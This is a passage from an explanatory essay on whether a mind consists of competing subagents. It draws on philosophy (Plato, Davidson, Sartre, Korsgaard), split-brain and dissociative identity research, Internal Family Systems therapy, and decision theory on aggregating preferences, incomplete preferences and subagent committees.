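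An agent can have several needs without having several learners. Hamidi and Deacon point out that a fixed formula can combine many drives into one reward, even if their weights change with circumstances, as long as the description of the agent's state includes those circumstances. They argue that strict survival limits are harder to express this way, which bears on whether every goal can be a single reward.

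A single learner can even reproduce the compromises that animals make between needs. Suppose an animal needs 10 units each of protein and carbohydrate, but its only food contains twice as much carbohydrate as protein. It might get as close as possible to both targets by eating 6 units of protein and 12 of carbohydrate. It might instead eat about 6.7 and 13.3, making the protein shortage equal to the carbohydrate excess, or meet its target for one nutrient and ignore the other. Biologists have found all three patterns in nature. Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) reproduced them in a simulated four-legged animal by changing how its body processed nutrients (*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*). The animal learned from one combined reward throughout, but a biologist who saw only what it ate could easily have concluded that it had two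 competing appetites.

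## Are the parts of a divided mind agents?

A mind can have several learning systems without containing several agents. In the simulation by Dulberg and colleagues, the food network assigned value to moves that led to food, but it did not plan and had no information about what the water network would do. When the dieter complains that part of her is sabotaging her diet, she may mean something much closer to a second person, with its own goal and some cunning in pursuing it. There are several arguments, old and new, for dividing the mind, but few of them support parts as elaborate as that.

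### Plato's argument from conflict

Plato, in the *Republic*, argues that the soul has three parts: reason, appetite, and spirit, which is the source of anger. The argument for separating reason from appetite goes like this:

1. The same thing cannot do or undergo opposites at the same time, in the same respect and in relation to the same object.
2. Wanting something and refusing it are opposites, like pulling an object closer and pushing it away.
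3. Some thirsty people refuse to drink.
4. So something in them wants the drink, and something else refuses it.

The qualifications in the first premise matter. A man who stands still while waving his arms seems to be both at rest and in motion, but his legs are at rest and his arms are moving. An archer seems to push and pull the bow at once, but one hand pushes while the other pulls. Plato thinks someone who is thirsty but refuses to drink is like the archer.

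Plato also has to insist that thirst is a desire for drink, not for good drink. Otherwise, someone could object that a thirsty person who decides the water is bad for her stops wanting it, and so has no conflict. If thirst doesn't depend on judging the drink to be good, it can continue after she has decided not to drink, and her refusal must come from something else, which Plato identifies as reasoning.

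Plato's case for spirit begins with Leontius, who notices corpses at a place of execution. He wants to look and is disgusted with himself for wanting to. He covers his head for a while, but then runs up to the bodies and angrily tells his eyes to take their fill. Since his anger opposes his desire, Plato concludes that anger doesn't belong to appetite. To separate anger from reason, he points out that small children are full of anger long before they can reason, and that animals have it too.

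Conflict alone doesn't establish the conclusion. Someone may want a flat because it is sunny and not want it because it is expensive. She is for it in one respect and against it in another, which the first premise allows, and one person can easily weigh the two. Plato's own example is a spinning top, which is at rest with respect to its axis and in motion with respect to its circumference, yet is one top. The axis and the circumference are parts only in a very weak sense, if at all, because neither could spin without the other.

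The argument would also produce too many parts. A person who is hungry and sleepy wants to go to the kitchen and wants to stay in bed. By the same reasoning, her appetite would have to split into a part for food and a part for sleep, and the part for food would have to split again whenever she was tempted by two foods.

Plato's remarks about children and animals are better evidence, because they show that one capacity can exist without another. Neuroscientists reason the same way when brain damage removes planning but leaves habit intact. But being separable doesn't make a capacity an agent, since a person can lose her eyesight and keep her hearing without either being an agent.

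### Causes that are not reasons

Davidson's "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982, reprinted in his *Problems of Rationality*, 2004) argues for dividing the mind, starting from irrationality rather than conflict. It uses an example borrowed from Freud. A man walking in a park trips over a branch and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will trip. On the tram home, he realises that the branch may be sticking out of the hedge, so he gets off, goes back and puts the branch back on the path.

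So far, the man has a reason for everything he does. For Davidson, this means that the man's beliefs and desires make each action look worthwhile to him and also cause it.

Now suppose he thinks that going back isn't worth the time and trouble, and he goes back anyway. He still has a reason for going, since he wants to remove a danger. Having reasons on both sides isn't irrational, and Davidson thinks people usually decide best when they keep all the considerations in view. The man's mistake is that he breaks his own principle of doing whatever he judges best, all things considered. His wish to move the branch influences him twice. First he weighs it against the trouble of going back and finds it too weak. Then it makes him ignore his principle without giving him any reason to think the principle wrong, so a mental state causes something without being a reason for it.

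Wishful thinking works the same way. A young man who wishes he had shapely calves may come to believe that he has them. The belief would please him, so he has a reason for wanting to hold it, but his wish isn't evidence that it is true.

These cases are hard to explain with a single, undivided mind. The result is merely non-rational if the wish acts like a knock on the head, and rational if the wish is a good reason for what it causes. Irrationality requires a mental cause that doesn't justify its effect. Davidson points out that such causes are common between people. A woman might grow a beautiful flower because she wants her neighbour to come into her garden, and he might come in to see it. Her wish caused his visit, but it wasn't his reason for coming. Davidson suggests that something similar can happen within one person if the mind contains partly independent structures, each more consistent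 than the whole.

Such a structure needs enough beliefs and desires to produce effects as intentional actions do, but Davidson denies that it must be an independent agent or contain a smaller one. The boundary between two structures lies where one mental state causes another without being a reason for it, and the same belief can belong to both sides. His division also differs from Plato's. When the dieter decides that, all things considered, she should leave the biscuits on the shelf, she has already counted her appetite among the considerations, so appetite and judgement are on the same side of the boundary at that point.

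If the boundary is defined this way, however, it is unclear how much the division explains. Saying that the dieter's mind has two parts may only repeat that her desire caused something it didn't justify. Davidson admits that such causes don't always involve irrationality. For example, humming a tune can bring back a forgotten name, and a person who sets out to change her own habits does so for reasons that the old habits don't supply. He also accepts that division has a limit, because we can only work out what someone believes and wants by assuming that she is mostly consistent. Too much division would leave us unable to say what she thinks.

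John Heil has argued that the divided mind is implausible once its metaphors are spelled out, and that irrationality can be explained without it. In *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*, Amen defends Davidson against both objections. Alfred Mele has developed the best-known alternative. In *Motivated irrationality* (2004), he argues that weak-willed people act for reasons and, in central cases, judge rationally what it would be best to do. They are irrational because they don't act on that judgement.

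In the book *Irrationality*, Mele (1987) draws on experimental psychology to explain how this can happen. A person's desire for something can be out of proportion to the value they place on it. The smell of biscuits may make the dieter want them more without making her think any better of buying them. If she doesn't look away or remind herself of her doctor's advice, she may buy them. Self-deception can also happen without one part of a person planning to mislead another. The young man may linger at flattering mirrors and forget unflattering photographs, and each small bias can bring him closer to the belief.

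Mele's account is more useful for understanding the dieter, because we can use it to predict when she is likely to lapse and what might help. Davidson could accept most of it, since a smell can affect her desire without being a reason for it. He attributes so little to the parts of a mind that his remaining disagreement with Mele is mainly about whether to call them parts.

*Multiplicity, self-narrative and akrasia* (2014) makes the stronger claim that a person whose beliefs and desires differ somewhat between contexts can judge what is best from the standpoint of "part of me" as well as from her own. On this view, weakness of will means acting on the judgement from the narrower standpoint. This fits a dieter who thinks, on the way home, "after today I deserve these". But the part still doesn't need to do any thinking of its own, because a whole person can adopt a narrow standpoint, as a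 lawyer does when she argues only for her client.

### The censor that has to know

Freud's early model of the mind included a part that did seem to think for itself, a censor that stood between the unconscious and consciousness and decided which thoughts could pass. In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), Jean-Paul Sartre objected that a censor can only hold back a shameful thought if it recognises the thought and knows to hide it. Sartre describes a patient who resists when the analyst comes close to the truth. The conscious patient can't be responsible for the resistance, since he doesn't know what he is hiding. The repressed desire can't be responsible either, since it is trying to get out. That leaves the censor, which must know the truth to conceal it. As *bad faith* (2019) puts it, the model has created a "second consciousness" that the ego cannot know.

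Sartre's objection is an instance of a wider problem, the homunculus regress. Suppose we explain how a person deceives herself by saying that a smaller person inside her does the deceiving. If the inner person has to know the truth and keep it from herself, we need another person inside her, and so on. The same problem arises if we say that a dieter can't resist biscuits because an inner manager has a weak will, since we then have to explain the manager's weak will.

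In *Brainstorms* (1978), the philosopher Daniel Dennett replied that inner agents are harmless as long as each is simpler than the whole it helps to explain. An intelligent system can consist of less intelligent ones, which can consist of still less intelligent ones. The regress ends at parts whose jobs are so simple that a machine could do them.

Sartre's censor could be simple in this way. Suppose the dieter feels a pang of shame whenever she sees her bathroom scales, and the pang makes her a little less likely to look next time. After some months, she never looks. She has kept herself from knowing her weight, but no part of her had to know it to hide it. The same mechanism could turn her away from tight trousers and letters from her doctor. Some part of her brain must process enough of what these things mean to produce the pang, but that takes much less than a second consciousness. Dennett's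 reply keeps the parts but makes them less like people, so it supports subagents only in a modest sense.

Sartre also worried about Freud's view, as Davidson discusses, because if actions and intentions belong to parts of a person, it is unclear whom we should hold responsible. For example, Leontius shouts at his eyes as if they were to blame, but everyone else would blame him.

### One body and one life

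In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard gives a reason to treat the whole person as the agent, however many parts that person has. She argues that a person needs to be unified, even without an indivisible self, because a person has to act and has only one body to act with. If the two halves of someone's brain sent opposite orders to their limbs, neither half would get anything done. The halves would have to agree on a plan, as a married couple sharing a house must.

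Korsgaard adds that deliberating also involves a kind of unity. When the dieter thinks about whether to buy the biscuits, she looks for reasons to act on one desire or the other, rather than waiting to see which is stronger. She therefore takes the position of someone who chooses between them. Korsgaard allows that the strongest desire may in fact determine what she does. Because the claim is about how a person must regard herself when she deliberates, brain scans can't refute it, but it also can't explain how the brain reaches a decision.

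The unity extends over time because most of what people care about, such as a career or a friendship, needs the cooperation of whoever will occupy the same body next year. Korsgaard compares a person to a state. People who share a territory become a state when they adopt a way of making decisions together, and no separate underlying entity has to exist. By the same comparison, the dieter's unity may be incomplete, because her procedure for making resolutions at night has little authority by the afternoon.

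Having one body does not prove that a person has only one decision-maker. Two people fighting over a steering wheel still move the car along a single path. In the brain, the basal ganglia may select one of several competing movements without any deliberation. Korsgaard accepts that agents come in different sizes, since groups can act as units. If something larger than a human body can be an agent, something smaller might be one too, provided it has its own way of making decisions.

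Roelofs, in *You are both one self and many selves*, distinguishes two meanings of "self". A persona, such as a personality, a life story or a set of values, emerges from mental processes. A substrate is whatever underlies those processes and makes them possible. Roelofs argues that several personas can conflict within one unified substrate. Leontius could then be two selves if a self is a persona, but one self if it is a substrate.

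This helps explain why the two sides in arguments about inner conflict are often discussing different things. Plato's evidence concerns what people want and feel, while those who insist on a single self often mean the brain or the consciousness in which the conflict takes place. Two unusual conditions challenge this distinction. Surgeons have partly divided the brains of split-brain patients, while people with dissociative identity disorder have physically whole brains but several personas.

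### What would make a part an agent?

Three conditions are useful for judging these cases:

- **Goals.** The part keeps steering towards some outcome as circumstances change, and that outcome differs from what the rest of the person is pursuing.
- **Information.** The part acts on information that other parts lack, or fails to act on information that they have.
- **Planning.** The part chooses what to do by predicting the results, including, in the most demanding case, how other parts will respond.

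All three are matters of degree. The dieter's craving has something like a goal, but it relies on her eyesight and memory and makes no plans. Her habit of turning into the shop barely has a goal, because it would continue for a while even if biscuits stopped giving her pleasure. A packet hidden in the car would be much better evidence of a part that plans if at night she sincerely could not remember hiding it, but her behaviour showed that the information was still guiding her.

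### Split-brain patients

The corpus callosum is a bundle of about 200 million nerve fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. Surgeons sometimes cut it to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading. Roger Sperry found that in animals after similar surgery, each hemisphere could perceive, learn and remember independently, as The Scientist's *Split Brain Syndrome* recounts. In the 1960s, he and Michael Gazzaniga began testing human patients.

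Their method relies on how the eyes connect to the brain. If a patient looks straight at a dot, a picture flashed to its left goes first to the right hemisphere, which controls the left hand. The left hemisphere, which controls speech in most people, receives whatever appears on the right. When researchers flashed a picture on the left, patients often said they had seen nothing, yet they could pick out the matching object with their left hand.

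In the 1970s, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a teenager they called P.S. They showed a chicken's foot to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right, then asked him to choose related pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left to a shovel. When they asked why, he said the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere had seen his left hand's choice but not the snowy scene that prompted it, and it came up with a plausible explanation.

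P.S. also provided some evidence of separate goals. When researchers asked what job he wanted, he said aloud that he would like to be a draughtsman. When only his right hemisphere saw the key word of the question, his left hand spelled out "automobile race" with lettered tiles. But he was unusual in having so much language in his right hemisphere, and many people have two career ambitions. In most split-brain experiments, both hemispheres follow the same instructions, so they have different information but not obviously different goals.

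Thomas Nagel concluded in 1971 that cases like these threaten the idea of a single person who is the subject of both experience and action. Yair Pinto and colleagues defended that idea in 2017, after testing two patients. When something appeared anywhere in their field of vision, the patients could report that it was there and where it was, in words or with either hand. But they could not compare a picture on the left with one on the right. According to a summary on OUPblog, the researchers think one agent sees the whole field and controls the whole body, while the two streams of visual information remain separate.

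Other researchers replied that the hemispheres might still be exchanging information. Gazzaniga and others pointed to cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere causes a movement that the other can detect. In an everyday example from Korsgaard, one hemisphere turns the neck to look at something, and the other feels the tug and looks too. A glance could reveal where a picture had appeared but not what it showed, which would fit what Pinto and colleagues found. Deeper brain connections, which the surgery leaves intact, might also carry simple signals. Discover notes that the results are hard to reconcile with the accepted account of the brain's wiring unless some such connections exist.

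The two sides also disagree about consciousness. *Phenomenal disunities in the split brain* argues against the view that patients have a unified experience but struggle to use all of it at once. The three conditions for agency don't settle that dispute, but they suggest that whether a patient is one agent or two may depend on the task. When an experimenter prevents the hemispheres from communicating, each can guide a hand using information that the other lacks. The same patient behaves like one person at home, where they can look around freely.

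Recent work suggests that a small remaining connection may be enough for this. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* compares three patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut in surgery with one who still had the splenium, the section at the back. The researchers tested vision, touch, spatial tasks and language, and expected the fourth patient to have trouble with some of them, but only the three patients with complete cuts showed the usual signs of disconnection. The surviving strip measured less than a centimetre, according to an abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society.

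Fernandez (2025), in *New findings in split-brain science*, reports that the finding challenges decades of assumptions about split-brain function. But it rests on one patient, whose brain may have reorganised after the operation. It also gives researchers a reason to check for surviving fibres before they draw conclusions from a patient who seems unified. The classic effects still appeared in all three patients with complete cuts, so they are harder to dismiss as a product of old methods. Split-brain experiments offer little reason to expect that people with the whole bundle intact have a hidden part that sees what they don't.

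### Dissociative identity disorder

People with dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder, experience two or more distinct identities. These can have different names, ages and wishes, and patients often report that one identity cannot remember what happened to another. If these reports were literally true, an identity might meet all three conditions.

In 2012, Rafaële Huntjens and colleagues tested whether information passes between identities. They recruited 11 patients, 27 healthy volunteers and another 23 volunteers who pretended to have the disorder. Each patient took the test as an identity that claimed not to know certain facts about another identity's life. She pressed one key for a few words she had just memorised and another for all other words, some of which were those supposedly unknown facts. People are usually slower to reject a word that means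 something to them, and the patients' response times showed that they recognised the facts. In an earlier experiment with 31 patients, published in 2003, Huntjens and colleagues found that memory for neutral words also carried over between identities.

These results count against the idea that each identity has its own store of information, but they don't show that the patients were lying. A person can recognise something without being able to recall it deliberately, and she may sincerely feel that a memory isn't hers. The experiments also can't rule out stronger barriers around the most painful memories.

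The identities can still react differently. In a 2012 study by Simone Reinders and colleagues, 11 patients listened to recordings about a traumatic memory, and their heart rate, blood pressure and brain activity depended on which of two identity states they were in. Eighteen healthy volunteers who tried to imitate the two states didn't reproduce these differences. This suggests that the disorder involves more than acting a part, although the volunteers imitated the states only for an experiment and hadn't lived with them for years.

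In the laboratory, a split-brain patient's hemispheres have separate information but mostly shared goals. People with dissociative identity disorder describe identities with different goals, but these identities appear to share much of their information. Each identity could plan, since the patient can plan in any of her states, but usually only one controls behaviour at a time. This is more like one planner whose values and self-image change with her state than several planners working at once. In Roelofs's terms, there are several personas and one substrate.

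### Talking to the parts

In Internal Family Systems (IFS) therapy, people without any such disorder treat their minds as a group of parts. Richard Schwartz, a family therapist, developed it in the 1980s after clients described their inner conflicts in ways that reminded him of quarrelling families. In IFS, "exiles" carry painful memories and feelings. "Managers" try to keep life under control so that nothing triggers the exiles. "Firefighters" step in when that fails, often by numbing the pain with food, drink or distraction. The therapy also assumes that everyone has a calm, compassionate "Self" that can listen to the parts.

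A therapist might treat the dieter's strict diet as the work of a manager and the biscuits after a bad day as the work of a firefighter. Both might be responding to an exile that remembers children mocking her at school. The therapist would ask her to focus on the urge to buy biscuits, find out what it fears would happen if she stopped, and eventually return to the old memory. The aim is for the firefighter to relax once the memory hurts less.

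In *Multiagent Models of Mind*, Sotala tries to explain these parts without assuming that they are little people. He treats the brain as a set of subsystems that communicate partly through a "global workspace", which makes whatever reaches consciousness available to all of them. He imagines a robot designed to avoid repeating past catastrophes. The robot would store a record of each disaster and the signs that came before it. One process would detect early signs and steer the robot away from them. Another would take drastic action if the danger came close anyway. The record corresponds to an exile, and the two processes to a manager and a firefighter. When one of these processes dominates consciousness, the person takes its interpretation of the situation as fact, which IFS calls "blending".

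In a later essay in the sequence, Sotala describes parts as clusters of beliefs, emotions and values that become active at different times, and that people can treat as small personalities, though he doesn't think they literally are full personalities. This claim is more modest than the language of IFS suggests, and more plausible. A process that recognises danger signs and triggers avoidance, such as a conditioned fear of dogs, needs a little information and something like a goal, but it doesn't have to plan.

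Trials of IFS are few and small. Hodgdon, Anderson and colleagues report that in their pilot study of *Internal Family Systems treatment* for PTSD, only 1 of the 13 people who completed 16 sessions still met the criteria for the disorder afterwards. The study had no comparison group, so some of these people might have improved without treatment, or with any attentive therapist. This summary of the results is also published by the therapy's own institute.

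Randomised trials give a more mixed picture:

| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shadick and colleagues, 2013 | 79 people with rheumatoid arthritis | Education about the disease | IFS group had less pain and better physical function after treatment; depressive symptoms were lower a year later |
| Haddock and colleagues, 2017 | 37 female students with depression | Established talking therapies | Both groups improved, with no significant difference |
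| Joss and colleagues, 2026 | 60 people with post-traumatic stress disorder | A nature-based stress reduction programme | Both groups improved, with no significant difference |

The most recent of these, *A randomized controlled trial of an online group-based internal family systems treatment* (Joss, Comeau and colleagues, 2026), had a particularly good comparison, because both groups of 30 received 16 weekly group sessions and eight individual counselling sessions. People in the IFS group attended more group sessions and were more satisfied with them. Symptoms didn't differ significantly between the groups, but a trial of this size would usually detect only a large difference, of about three quarters of a standard deviation, so the treatments may not be equally effective. Still, people also improved in the comparison programme, which wasn't built on IFS, so we can't credit the improvement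 to working with parts.

Even clear success for IFS would not show that parts are agents. Sailors can find their position by assuming that the stars revolve around the Earth, because the method depends only on where the stars appear in the sky. Speaking kindly to a "firefighter" might help the dieter because it makes her less ashamed, because it leads her to face a memory she has avoided, or because she likes her therapist. Any of these could happen even if no part of her mind were an agent.

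What clients report about their parts is not strong evidence either. If a therapist asks an urge how old it is and what it is afraid of, the client will probably find an answer, just as P.S. had a ready explanation for the shovel, and it may feel like a discovery. A better test, modelled on the experiments on dissociative identity disorder, would be to check whether a part has information that the client can't reach in any other way. Researchers could also test whether the language of parts contributes to the therapy's benefits by comparing IFS with a version that keeps the attention, the memories and the compassion, but has the dieter speak throughout about what she herself wants and fears.

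## Can competing parts combine into one utility maximiser?

In the simulation by Dulberg and colleagues, the four networks often favoured different moves, but the agent added up their estimates and usually took the move with the highest total. It would have looked much like a single maximiser. A mind could also combine its parts by voting, or by acting only when no part objects, and it might then behave quite differently. These methods require each part only to rank the options, not to be an agent, although bargaining between parts requires more.

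### Majority rule

Suppose the dieter has a free afternoon in which she could eat, rest or work, and three drives rank the options like this:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hunger | Eat | Rest | Work |
| Fatigue | Rest | Work | Eat |
| Ambition | Work | Eat | Rest |

Majority voting among three drives can produce circular preferences even when each drive ranks the options consistently. Hunger might rank eating first, then resting, then working. Fatigue might rank resting first, then working, then eating, while ambition ranks working first, then eating, then resting. Two of the three drives then prefer eating to resting, two prefer resting to working, and two prefer working to eating. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

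Her choice then depends on the order in which she considers the options, because she picks whichever comes up last. If she compares resting with working, and then the winner with eating, she eats. If she starts with eating and resting, she ends up working. If she would also pay a little for each improvement, someone could use her as a money pump.

Majority voting among drives doesn't always produce cycles. If three drives each rank three options at random, the chance of a cycle is only 1 in 18. Cycles can't occur if the options lie along a line, such as portion sizes, and each drive ranks sizes lower the further they are from its favourite.

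In 1954, the mathematician Kenneth May looked for this kind of cycle in people. He asked 62 college students to compare three imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. The rankings of the partners on these qualities formed the same circular arrangement as those of the three drives above. Seventeen students had circular preferences, all in the direction that a majority vote among the qualities would predict. The other 45 had consistent rankings. Some people may therefore decide by counting the qualities that favour each option, but most of May's students apparently did something else.

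Other voting methods have problems too. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow considered methods that use only the parts' rankings of three or more options. He proved that no such method can always produce a consistent overall ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and rank each pair of options solely by how the parts rank that pair, unless it always follows the same part. One way to avoid this problem is to consider how strongly each part prefers one option to another.

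### Adding up utilities

Suppose the three drives have these utilities, which match their rankings:

| | Eat | Rest | Work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hunger | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Fatigue | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Ambition | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 14 | 13 |

The totals are ordinary numbers, so they can't form a cycle. The dieter now ranks eating above resting and resting above working. If fatigue counted double, the totals would be 15, 24 and 16, and she would rest.

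In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved that a weighted sum is the only possibility under certain conditions. He was writing about individuals in a society, but the mathematics also applies to parts of a person. The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. Each part's preferences over lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
2. The preferences of the whole satisfy them too.
3. Whenever every part is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the whole.

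It follows that the utility function of the whole must have the form

U = w₁·u₁ + w₂·u₂ + … + wₙ·uₙ + c

where uᵢ is the utility function of part i, wᵢ is its weight and c is a constant. If the whole must also prefer a lottery whenever some part prefers it and no part objects, all the weights can be positive.

By the third assumption, the whole's utility can depend only on the parts' utilities. If a fair coin decides between any two lotteries, each part's expected utility is the average of its utilities for the two lotteries, and the same is true of the whole. So when the rule that combines the parts' utilities is given the average of each part's two utilities, it must return the average of the whole's two utilities. Only a weighted sum plus a constant does this.

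The theorem doesn't prove that competing parts will combine into a utility maximiser, because its second assumption is that the whole already is one. It also doesn't settle the weights. Multiplying all of hunger's utilities by ten leaves its preferences unchanged, but makes it count ten times as much in the sum unless its weight falls to a tenth. Something else has to determine how much a unit of hunger's utility is worth in units of ambition's.

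### When the parts have different beliefs

Harsanyi's lotteries have known odds, so the parts never disagree about how likely anything is. Suppose instead that a friend invites the dieter to tea, and her parts disagree about what will be served. The part that wants comfort expects cake, and the part concerned for her health expects fruit.

| | Utility if cake | Utility if fruit | Chance of cake | Expected utility |
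| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comfort | 1 | −1 | 90% | 0.8 |
| Health | −1 | 1 | 10% | 0.8 |

Staying at home is worth 0 to both parts, and the walk takes only 0.1 off each part's utility, so both prefer to go. But if she adds their utilities with equal weights, cake and fruit each come to 0, and the walk lowers the total to −0.2. She would then stay at home whatever single probability she gave to cake.

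Different weights could fix this example but not the general problem. When parts differ in both beliefs and values, combining them into one set of probabilities and one utility function will generally violate some preference they all share, unless one part alone determines the result. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser showed this in 1979, and Philippe Mongin showed it in a more general setting in 1995. Violating a shared preference may not be a great loss. Here, the two parts agree about the tea only because they disagree about the cake, and at least one of them must be badly wrong about it. A sensible person would want to settle that question before going out.

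If the parts don't settle the question, they can in effect bet on it. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, has shown that when parts have different beliefs, a compromise that is efficient as judged by those beliefs must give more weight over time to the parts that predict better. If comfort and health start with equal weights and the friend serves cake, comfort's weight rises to 90 percent and health's falls to 10 percent. An observer would see the dieter become much more interested in comfort after learning that the friend served cake, and no fixed weighted sum would explain the change.

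### Giving every part a veto

A mind could avoid weighting its parts by making a change only when no part objects. When the parts disagree about two options, the whole has no preference between them, so its preferences are incomplete.

Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, test for such gaps with what philosophers call sweetening. Suppose someone has no preference between bowling and a picnic, then learns that the tram to the picnic costs ten cents more than she thought. If she had valued the two outings equally, she should now prefer bowling. But she may well still have no preference, even though she would certainly prefer the picnic at the lower fare to the picnic at the higher one. Similarly, a person who can save only one of her parents from death may have no preference between them, and a small practical advantage to saving one wouldn't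 decide the matter.

Bales and colleagues argue that such people need not be irrational. They add that a finite mind can't consistently rank infinitely many possible outcomes, so nobody could satisfy a theory that requires such a ranking. Their examples are persuasive, but they are thought experiments. Real choices are harder to interpret, because a person with no preference still ends up doing something. In *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025) propose a statistical method that gives each option an upper and a lower utility, which allows for pairs that can't be compared. They show how researchers could use choice data to reject the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete, and apply their methods to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio.

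Economists can describe incomplete preferences almost as precisely as complete ones. In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2004), Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok kept the other axioms, with a suitable version of continuity, and showed that a set of utility functions then takes the place of the single one. For any lotteries p and q,

p is at least as good as q if and only if EU(p) ≥ EU(q) for every u in the set

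Two functions are enough for the outings:

| | Bowling | Picnic, dearer fare | Picnic, cheaper fare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Function 1 | 6 | 5 | 5.1 |
| Function 2 | 5 | 6 | 6.1 |

Both functions rank the cheaper picnic above the more expensive one, but they differ on whether bowling ranks above or below the picnics. No single function could represent both the shared ranking and this difference. It would have to give bowling the same number as each picnic, so the two picnics would have the same number and the cheaper one would no longer rank higher.

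Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* extends this approach to cases without known odds, where the members of the set can differ in their probabilities as well as utilities. A veto can therefore work for comfort and health even when they disagree about the cake. According to *A Maximum Theorem for Incomplete Preferences* (2020), the main argument for assuming completeness seems to be that it makes the mathematics easier.

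### A committee that avoids sure losses

Bales and colleagues describe how people with incomplete preferences can lose money if they are willing to swap any two options they have no preference between. In the outings example, someone with a bowling ticket swaps it for the picnic at the higher fare, since she has no preference between them. She then pays a few cents to get the picnic at the lower fare, swaps that for bowling, and can start again. None of these trades goes against her preferences, but she loses money on every round.

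In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth avoids this by assuming that an agent with no preference keeps what it has. He imagines a committee of two choosing a pizza. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and the committee changes its order only if neither objects. It will swap plain cheese for either topping, but will never swap one topping for the other. No trade lowers either member's utility, so if both care about money, no series of trades can return the committee to its original pizza with less money.

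Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any consistent preferences over a finite set of options, however many gaps they have. The committee can have one member for each complete ranking that fits the agent's existing preferences. Its members then all agree on how to rank two options exactly when the agent prefers one to the other. Usually far fewer members are enough, and mathematicians call the smallest sufficient number the order dimension.

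The committee can also represent preferences that depend on the past. Someone may prefer New York to Boston if she has come from Washington, but Boston to New York if she has come from Philadelphia. Wentworth treats "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia" as different states, and she cannot swap one for the other. Because human behaviour often depends on its history, he hypothesises that it approximates the choices of a committee of utility maximisers in most situations, and he thinks researchers could in principle test this. But splitting states this way has the same weakness as redescribing outcomes to save a utility function, because if researchers may add a new state whenever the past seems to matter, the committee will fit almost anything.

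Some evidence suggests that people prefer to keep what they have. In 1989, the economist Jack Knetsch gave some participants a mug and others a chocolate bar, then let them swap their item for the other one. About 90 percent of each group kept what they had been given, although people who chose freely between the two split almost evenly. A committee of a mug-lover and a chocolate-lover would behave like this, but so would an undivided person who dislikes losses more than she enjoys gains. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler later found that the reluctance to trade could disappear when experimenters changed how they presented the items, so it may not be a lasting feature of anyone's preferences.

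Wentworth's argument shows less about minds than his title suggests. The committee members come from a mathematical construction that works for any consistent set of incomplete preferences, so it would produce "subagents" even for a person with no inner division. Someone who follows the rule "don't swap unless the new option is better in every way I care about" acts exactly like a committee. In the comments on his post, Wentworth replied to this objection by conjecturing that such behaviour would evolve more easily with actual subagents, since rearranging them would still leave a system that avoids cycles. Because the conjecture is about how brains evolved, it has to be tested with evidence from brains.

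### A contract that both sides want

Wentworth later changed his mind about the committee. The AI researcher Nate Soares had objected that its members would make deals with each other, and in 2023 Wentworth and David Lorell developed this objection into an argument that the committee wastes opportunities. Their example is again a shared pizza. The order of preference below is theirs, while the numbers only show each topping's rank.

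| | John | David |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John would veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto one from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose that on 40 evenings they have a mushroom pizza and can swap it only for anchovy, and on another 20 they have anchovy and can swap it only for pepperoni. With both vetoes, they never swap.

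John and David might agree to give up both vetoes, but then all 40 mushroom pizzas become anchovy, which is bad for John. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. David gives up his veto for certain, and a coin toss at the start decides whether John gives up his.

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's total | David's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both keep their vetoes | 40 | 20 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
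| Both give up their vetoes | 0 | 40 | 20 | 100 | 160 |
| Randomised contract, on average | 20 | 20 | 20 | 120 | 120 |

The probability of one half keeps the expected number of anchovy pizzas at 20. On average, the contract therefore turns 20 mushroom pizzas into pepperoni and changes nothing else. Since both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, both gain in expectation, whatever their exact utilities.

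The argument applies whenever an agent prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them, as with the two picnics and bowling. Wentworth and Lorell show that if no such trio exists, a utility function can represent the preferences. They argue that if one does exist, a suitably randomised contract will bring some improvement. They infer that a system with such gaps in its preferences has an incentive to fill them, by contract among its parts or by precommitment, until it acts as a single utility maximiser.

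### Can foresight replace the contract?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that the loss comes from a short-sighted rule for using the vetoes, not from the gaps themselves. Under this rule, the pizza-eaters judge each swap by comparing the new pizza with the current one, ignoring what may come later. Thornley would have the agent compare whole sequences of trades, reject any sequence if another available one is at least as good on every utility function and better on at least one, and choose freely among the rest. If the pizza-eaters know in advance what will happen on the 60 evenings, they can plan to accept anchovy on 20 of the mushroom evenings and pepperoni on all 20 anchovy evenings. This gives them everything the contract would, without having to decide whether anchovy is better than mushroom.

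An agent that can't see ahead would miss the gain without knowing it, so it would have no reason to change its preferences. Thornley concludes that Wentworth and Lorell's argument needs a far-sighted designer who sets the preferences of a short-sighted agent. Wentworth and Lorell had mentioned this possibility themselves and suggested that evolution could be the designer.

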